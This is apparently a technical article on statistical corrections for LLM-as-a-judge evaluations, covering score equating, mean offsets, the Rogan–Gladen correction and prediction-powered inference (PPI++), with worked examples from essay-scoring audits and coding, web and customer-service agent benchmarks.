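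The developer corrects a judge by treating its scores as results from a new version of a test and human scores for the same work as results from the old version. Kolen warns that equating adjusts for differences in difficulty, not in content. If two tests measure different things, their scores are not interchangeable even after conversion. Likewise, converting a judge's scores does not make them interchangeable with the experts' scores if the judge values different qualities.

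### What 100 human-scored essays can correct

Sunkavalli tested these corrections on the Portuguese essays from the audit, after completing the planned analyses. Each of 200 random splits used 100 human-scored essays to set the correction and 400 others to test it. The error in the table is the square root of the average squared distance from the human scores, on the exam's 1,000-point scale. The last two columns are for Nova Lite, one of the harshest judges, and show shares of all essays at a pass mark of 600.

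| Correction | Average error, all judges | Wrongly failed by Nova Lite | Wrongly passed by Nova Lite |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 191 | 56% | 1% |
| Mean offset | 160 | 10% | 16% |
| Linear | 154 | 10% | 16% |
| Equipercentile | 178 | 14% | 14% |

Most of the improvement came from a small sample. Correcting by a mean offset reduced the error to 167 points with 10 human-scored essays and to 162 with 30.

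The remaining error is large. The human scores had a standard deviation of about 180 points, so giving every essay the average human score would have produced an error of about 180. The uncorrected judges did worse than that, and the best correction did only 26 points better. Even after the offset, Nova Lite put 26% of the essays on the wrong side of the pass mark. The offset raised every score by the same amount, so it left the judge's ranking of the essays unchanged and moved some weak essays above the pass mark along with many good ones.

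Sunkavalli attributes the poor equipercentile result to overfitting to chance features of the 100 essays. But the judges' weak correlation with the human scores, about .515 on average, is enough to explain it. If two sets of scores have the same average, the same standard deviation s and a correlation of r, the error is s√(2(1 − r)), which here is 177 points. A regression line, which pulls uncertain scores towards the average, would have an error of s√(1 − r²), or 154 points. That is the figure in the linear row, so Sunkavalli's linear method was probably closer to regression than to Kolen's linear equating. When a judge agrees only loosely with people, a correction that makes its scores look like human scores does not make them as accurate as possible.

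A single offset also works poorly if the judge overrates weak work and underrates strong work, as some of the essay judges did. A developer cannot assume that an offset that suits one kind of work will suit another. The judges' severity changed by amounts ranging from −0.84 to +0.42 standard deviations of the human scores between the Portuguese and English essays.

### When the judge changes

An offset can also become outdated when a provider updates the judge. In the audit's five pairs of model versions, the average score changed by 19 to 133 points. Switching from Claude Sonnet 4.5 to Sonnet 4.6, the pair with the largest change, would have lowered a school's average score by 133 points even if its students' writing had not changed. When Sunkavalli corrected each version with 100 human-scored essays, the false decline averaged 0.1 points, though any single correction could still be wrong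 by about 13 points in either direction.

A developer can detect such a change without new human scores by running both versions on the same essays and testing whether the average difference is zero. With 20 essays, this check caught four of the five changes at least 86% of the time. Detecting the smallest, the 19-point drop from Claude Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6, took about 100 essays. The difference between two versions varied from essay to essay, with a standard deviation of 47 to 104 points. An average over 20 essays therefore has a standard error of 11 to 23 points, which can easily hide a 19-point change.

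Monitoring the judge's agreement with human scores was less effective. With 20 essays, it caught even the 133-point drop only 77% of the time, and it did not show the size or direction of the change. The direct comparison requires scores from the old version, which developers should save because a provider may withdraw a model, as happened with Claude Sonnet 4 during the audit.

### Correcting a pass rate

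Pass or fail verdicts need a different correction, because the size of the bias depends on how often the agent succeeds. Suppose a judge passes 90% of successful work (its true acceptance rate) and has a false acceptance rate of 30%. If the agent succeeds on half of its tasks, the judge will pass 0.9 × 50% + 0.3 × 50% = 60% of its work. Rearranging this calculation gives the Rogan–Gladen correction, which two statisticians published in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test:

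true rate = (judged rate − false acceptance) / (true acceptance − false acceptance)

In this case, (0.60 − 0.30) / (0.90 − 0.30) = 0.50. The denominator, 0.60, is Youden's J, which measures how well the judge separates successes from failures.

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) uses the same error rates to show that a judge's bias can go in either direction. A judge with these error rates overstates an agent's success rate when the true rate is below 75% and understates it when the true rate is above 75%. An agent that succeeds on 20% of tasks gets a judged rate of 42%, while one that succeeds on 90% gets 84%.

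The correction makes the estimate less precise, because the developer must estimate both error rates from a limited sample and then divide by a number below 1. Suppose people label 100 successes and 100 failures, and the judge scores an unlimited amount of other work. By Lee and colleagues' formula, the 95% interval around a corrected rate of 50% is about ±9 points. If people instead labelled 200 randomly chosen trajectories and the developer ignored the judge, the interval would be about ±7 points. A judge that is equally accurate on good and bad work must be right at least about 85% of the time for the correction to give a more precise estimate than human labels alone.

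Lee and colleagues checked seven judges against human votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where people choose the better of two chatbots' answers. None was accurate enough to improve on using human labels alone, although GPT-4.1 mini was on another benchmark, AlpacaEval. On the Chatbot Arena votes, the correction reduced GPT-4.1 mini's bias for all six older chatbots tested. But the 95% intervals for their win rates were 18 to 27 points wide on average, too wide to separate chatbots of similar quality.

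When the judge is accurate, the correction matters most for rare outcomes. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), GPT-5.4 judged whether two reviewers of a scientific paper had made the same criticism. It recognised 87.1% of true matches and wrongly reported a match for 3.2% of the other pairs. With these error rates, a judged rate of 20% stays at 20% after correction, but a judged rate of 6% falls to 3.3%. The paper's main conclusions were the same with or without the correction.

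A small sample can make the corrected score meaningless. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) used a judge to check whether recommended items were in a catalogue. For one film catalogue, the labelled sample included only three items from outside it, and three of the four corrected rates were below zero. In *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026), each of two conditions had 48 labelled cases, and the interval for the difference between them still included zero. The formula also fails if the judge never reports a problem. Zhang and colleagues studied a coffee-ordering agent whose automatic check missed all 23 confirmed defects. Its corrected defect rate would be zero or negative.

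### When the worker agent changes

Human labels are expensive, so a developer may want to measure a judge's error rates on one agent and reuse them for the next. The Rogan–Gladen correction can be used this way if the new agent differs from the first only in how often it succeeds. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) tested the correction when the labelled sample had a different success rate from the work being scored, and found that its average bias stayed below 0.7 percentage points. Another method, which converted the judge's scores directly into expected human scores, was wrong by up to 14 points.

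The judge must still pass the same share of successes and the same share of failures for both agents. Li found that this often isn't true, because judges accept stronger agents' failures more readily. The effect on the correction follows from the formula. Let T and F be the judge's true and false acceptance rates for the old agent, and let J = T − F. For the new agent, whose true success rate is p, the rates are T + t and F + f. The judge then passes this share of the new agent's work:

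judged rate = (T + t) · p + (F + f) · (1 − p) = F + J · p + δ, where δ = t · p + f · (1 − p)

The term δ is the change in the judged rate that comes only from the judge's new error rates. Applying the old correction means subtracting F and dividing by J:

corrected rate = p + δ/J

The remaining error is therefore the change in the judge's error divided by J, the judge's old ability to separate successes from failures. J is below 1 for any imperfect judge, so the correction enlarges that change.

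Suppose both agents succeed on 50% of tasks and the judge passes 90% of successes by either agent. It passes 30% of the old agent's failures but 42% of the new agent's, because the new agent's failures look more convincing. The judged rates are 60% and 66%, so the uncorrected comparison shows a false improvement of 6 points. Correcting both rates with the judge's error rates on the old agent gives the correct 50% for the old agent but (0.66 − 0.30)/(0.90 − 0.30) = 60% for the new one, which increases the false improvement to 10 points.

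The correction is still useful when the judge treats both agents alike and their true success rates are far apart. If the true success rate rose from 50% to 70% and the judge's error rates stayed the same, the judged rate would rise by only 12 points, and the correction would restore the full 20. But successive versions of an agent usually perform similarly, so the correction has little to restore, and a small change in the judge's error rates can outweigh it.

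Li measured the result on the 20 pairs of coding-agent versions from SWE-bench Verified, correcting each new version's score with error rates from the old version. The table gives the average size of the error in the comparison, in percentage points.

| Judge | No correction | Old error rates |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 3.3 | 20.3 |
| GPT-5 mini | 2.9 | 21.8 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 5.1 | 16.5 |
| Average of the three | 3.8 | 19.5 |

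The correction made 59 of the 60 comparisons worse. In 35% of them, it gave a success rate below 0% or above 100%, which Li replaced with the nearest possible value. The judges' median J was only 0.19 to 0.38, so the correction multiplied any change in their errors by roughly three to five. It multiplied sampling noise too, but noise explains only part of the added error. In simulations where the judges treated all agents alike, the correction increased the error 1.7 times on average, compared with 5.2 times in the real data.

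Correction raised the error by less in some other cases. For Claude Opus 5.5, which judged only part of the coding data, the error rose from 3.5 to 5.2 points. In the AgentRewardBench data on web agents, it rose from 4.3 to 6.7. On the tau-bench customer-service tasks, where the judges separated successes from failures poorly, the error was about four times as large with correction as without it.

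Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found that sharing error rates between two models can also make the worse one look clearly better. On biology questions from the benchmark MMLU-Pro, Gemma 3 12B was truly 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B. The raw verdicts of the judge, Mistral Large, put Gemma 12.7 points behind, and a Rogan–Gladen correction with one shared set of error rates put it 33.0 points behind, with a 95% interval that excluded any advantage for Gemma. When Fiedler measured error rates separately for each model, the estimated difference was close to zero, but the interval ran from −64 to +53 points.

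Fiedler recommends reporting J for each model and the difference between the two, both with intervals. In the biology case, J was 0.09 for Gemma and 0.38 for Qwen, a clear sign that the models should not share error rates. Sharing can still fail when the check finds no clear difference. On maths questions, where the two models were almost equally accurate, the intervals for the difference in J included zero, yet the shared correction turned a true gap of +0.3 points into −8.9. The check also requires human labels for both models, which removes much of the saving in labelling that made sharing attractive.

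### Labelling a sample of the current agent's work

Prediction-powered inference measures the judge's error on a small random sample of the work now being scored, so it doesn't rely on old error rates. People label the sample, and the developer subtracts the judge's average error on it from the judged rate for all the work. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) describes both this method and the Rogan–Gladen correction.

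Suppose the judge passes 66% of the new agent's 1,000 trajectories, and people label a random sample of 100 from the full set. In that sample, the judge passes 64 and people pass 49, so the judge's pass rate is 15 percentage points too high. Subtracting 15 points from 66% gives a corrected rate of 51%. This correction works even if the judge inflated an earlier agent's pass rate by less, because the sample contains only the new agent's work.

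This basic version gives the judge full weight even if its verdicts are mostly noise. A refinement called PPI++ starts with the human result and lets the developer choose how much weight, w, to give the judge:

estimate = human rate in the sample + w × (judged rate for all the work − judged rate in the sample)

With w = 1, this gives the same 51% as before, and with w = 0 it uses only the human labels and gives 49%. PPI++ sets w to the value that should make the estimate most precise, which is about 0.5 for a judge that passes 90% of successes and 42% of failures. As the judge gets worse, w falls towards 0 and the estimate relies more on the human labels, whereas the Rogan–Gladen correction divides by an ever smaller number.

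PPI++ was the most reliable method in Fiedler's tests, but it didn't fully correct the biology comparison. It correctly put Gemma ahead, but by 14.9 points instead of 4.8, with a 95% interval from 5.9 to 23.7. How the developer picks the sample also matters. According to *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026), most applications of the method to AI evaluation assume that earlier results do not influence which cases people label. A developer who asks people to check only suspicious trajectories would need a version of the method designed for that.

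### How many labels the judge saves

Li recommends comparing two versions of an agent by choosing tasks at random, labelling both versions' work on each, and applying PPI++ to the difference. The labels can come from people, or from software tests where those exist. Li simulated such audits with 80 tasks and compared the widths of the 95% intervals, in percentage points.

| Method | Coding agents | Web agents |
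|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 14.9 | 15.8 |
| Prediction-powered inference, full weight on the judge | 19.8 | 17.6 |
| PPI++ | 14.2 | 13.8 |

PPI++ narrowed the interval by only 5% for the coding agents and 13% for the web agents, and giving the judge full weight made the interval wider than using no judge. With 80 tasks, coverage was close to the intended 95%, but with 20 it fell to about 90% on the web tasks, so Li suggests a rough minimum of 40.

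The saving in labels is small because two versions of an agent mostly succeed and fail on the same tasks. Only the tasks where their results differ help show which version is better, and judges tend to be less accurate on those. The saving depends on ρ, the correlation across tasks between the judged difference and the true difference. With an ideal weight, each label used with the judge is as informative as 1/(1 − ρ²) labels used alone. The median ρ was 0.46 for the web agents and 0.21 for the coding agents, so 100 labelled tasks were as informative as about 127 and 105 tasks without the judge.

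Li works through an example in which two versions get different results on 25% of tasks and their success rates differ by 5 points. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference across a benchmark of 300 tasks, a developer needs to label about 217 tasks without a judge and 202 with one as informative as the median web judge. If the developer wants to know which version will do better on future tasks, the numbers rise to 778 and 613. The judge then reduces the number of labelled tasks needed by 165, but 613 is still more than twice the number of tasks in the benchmark.
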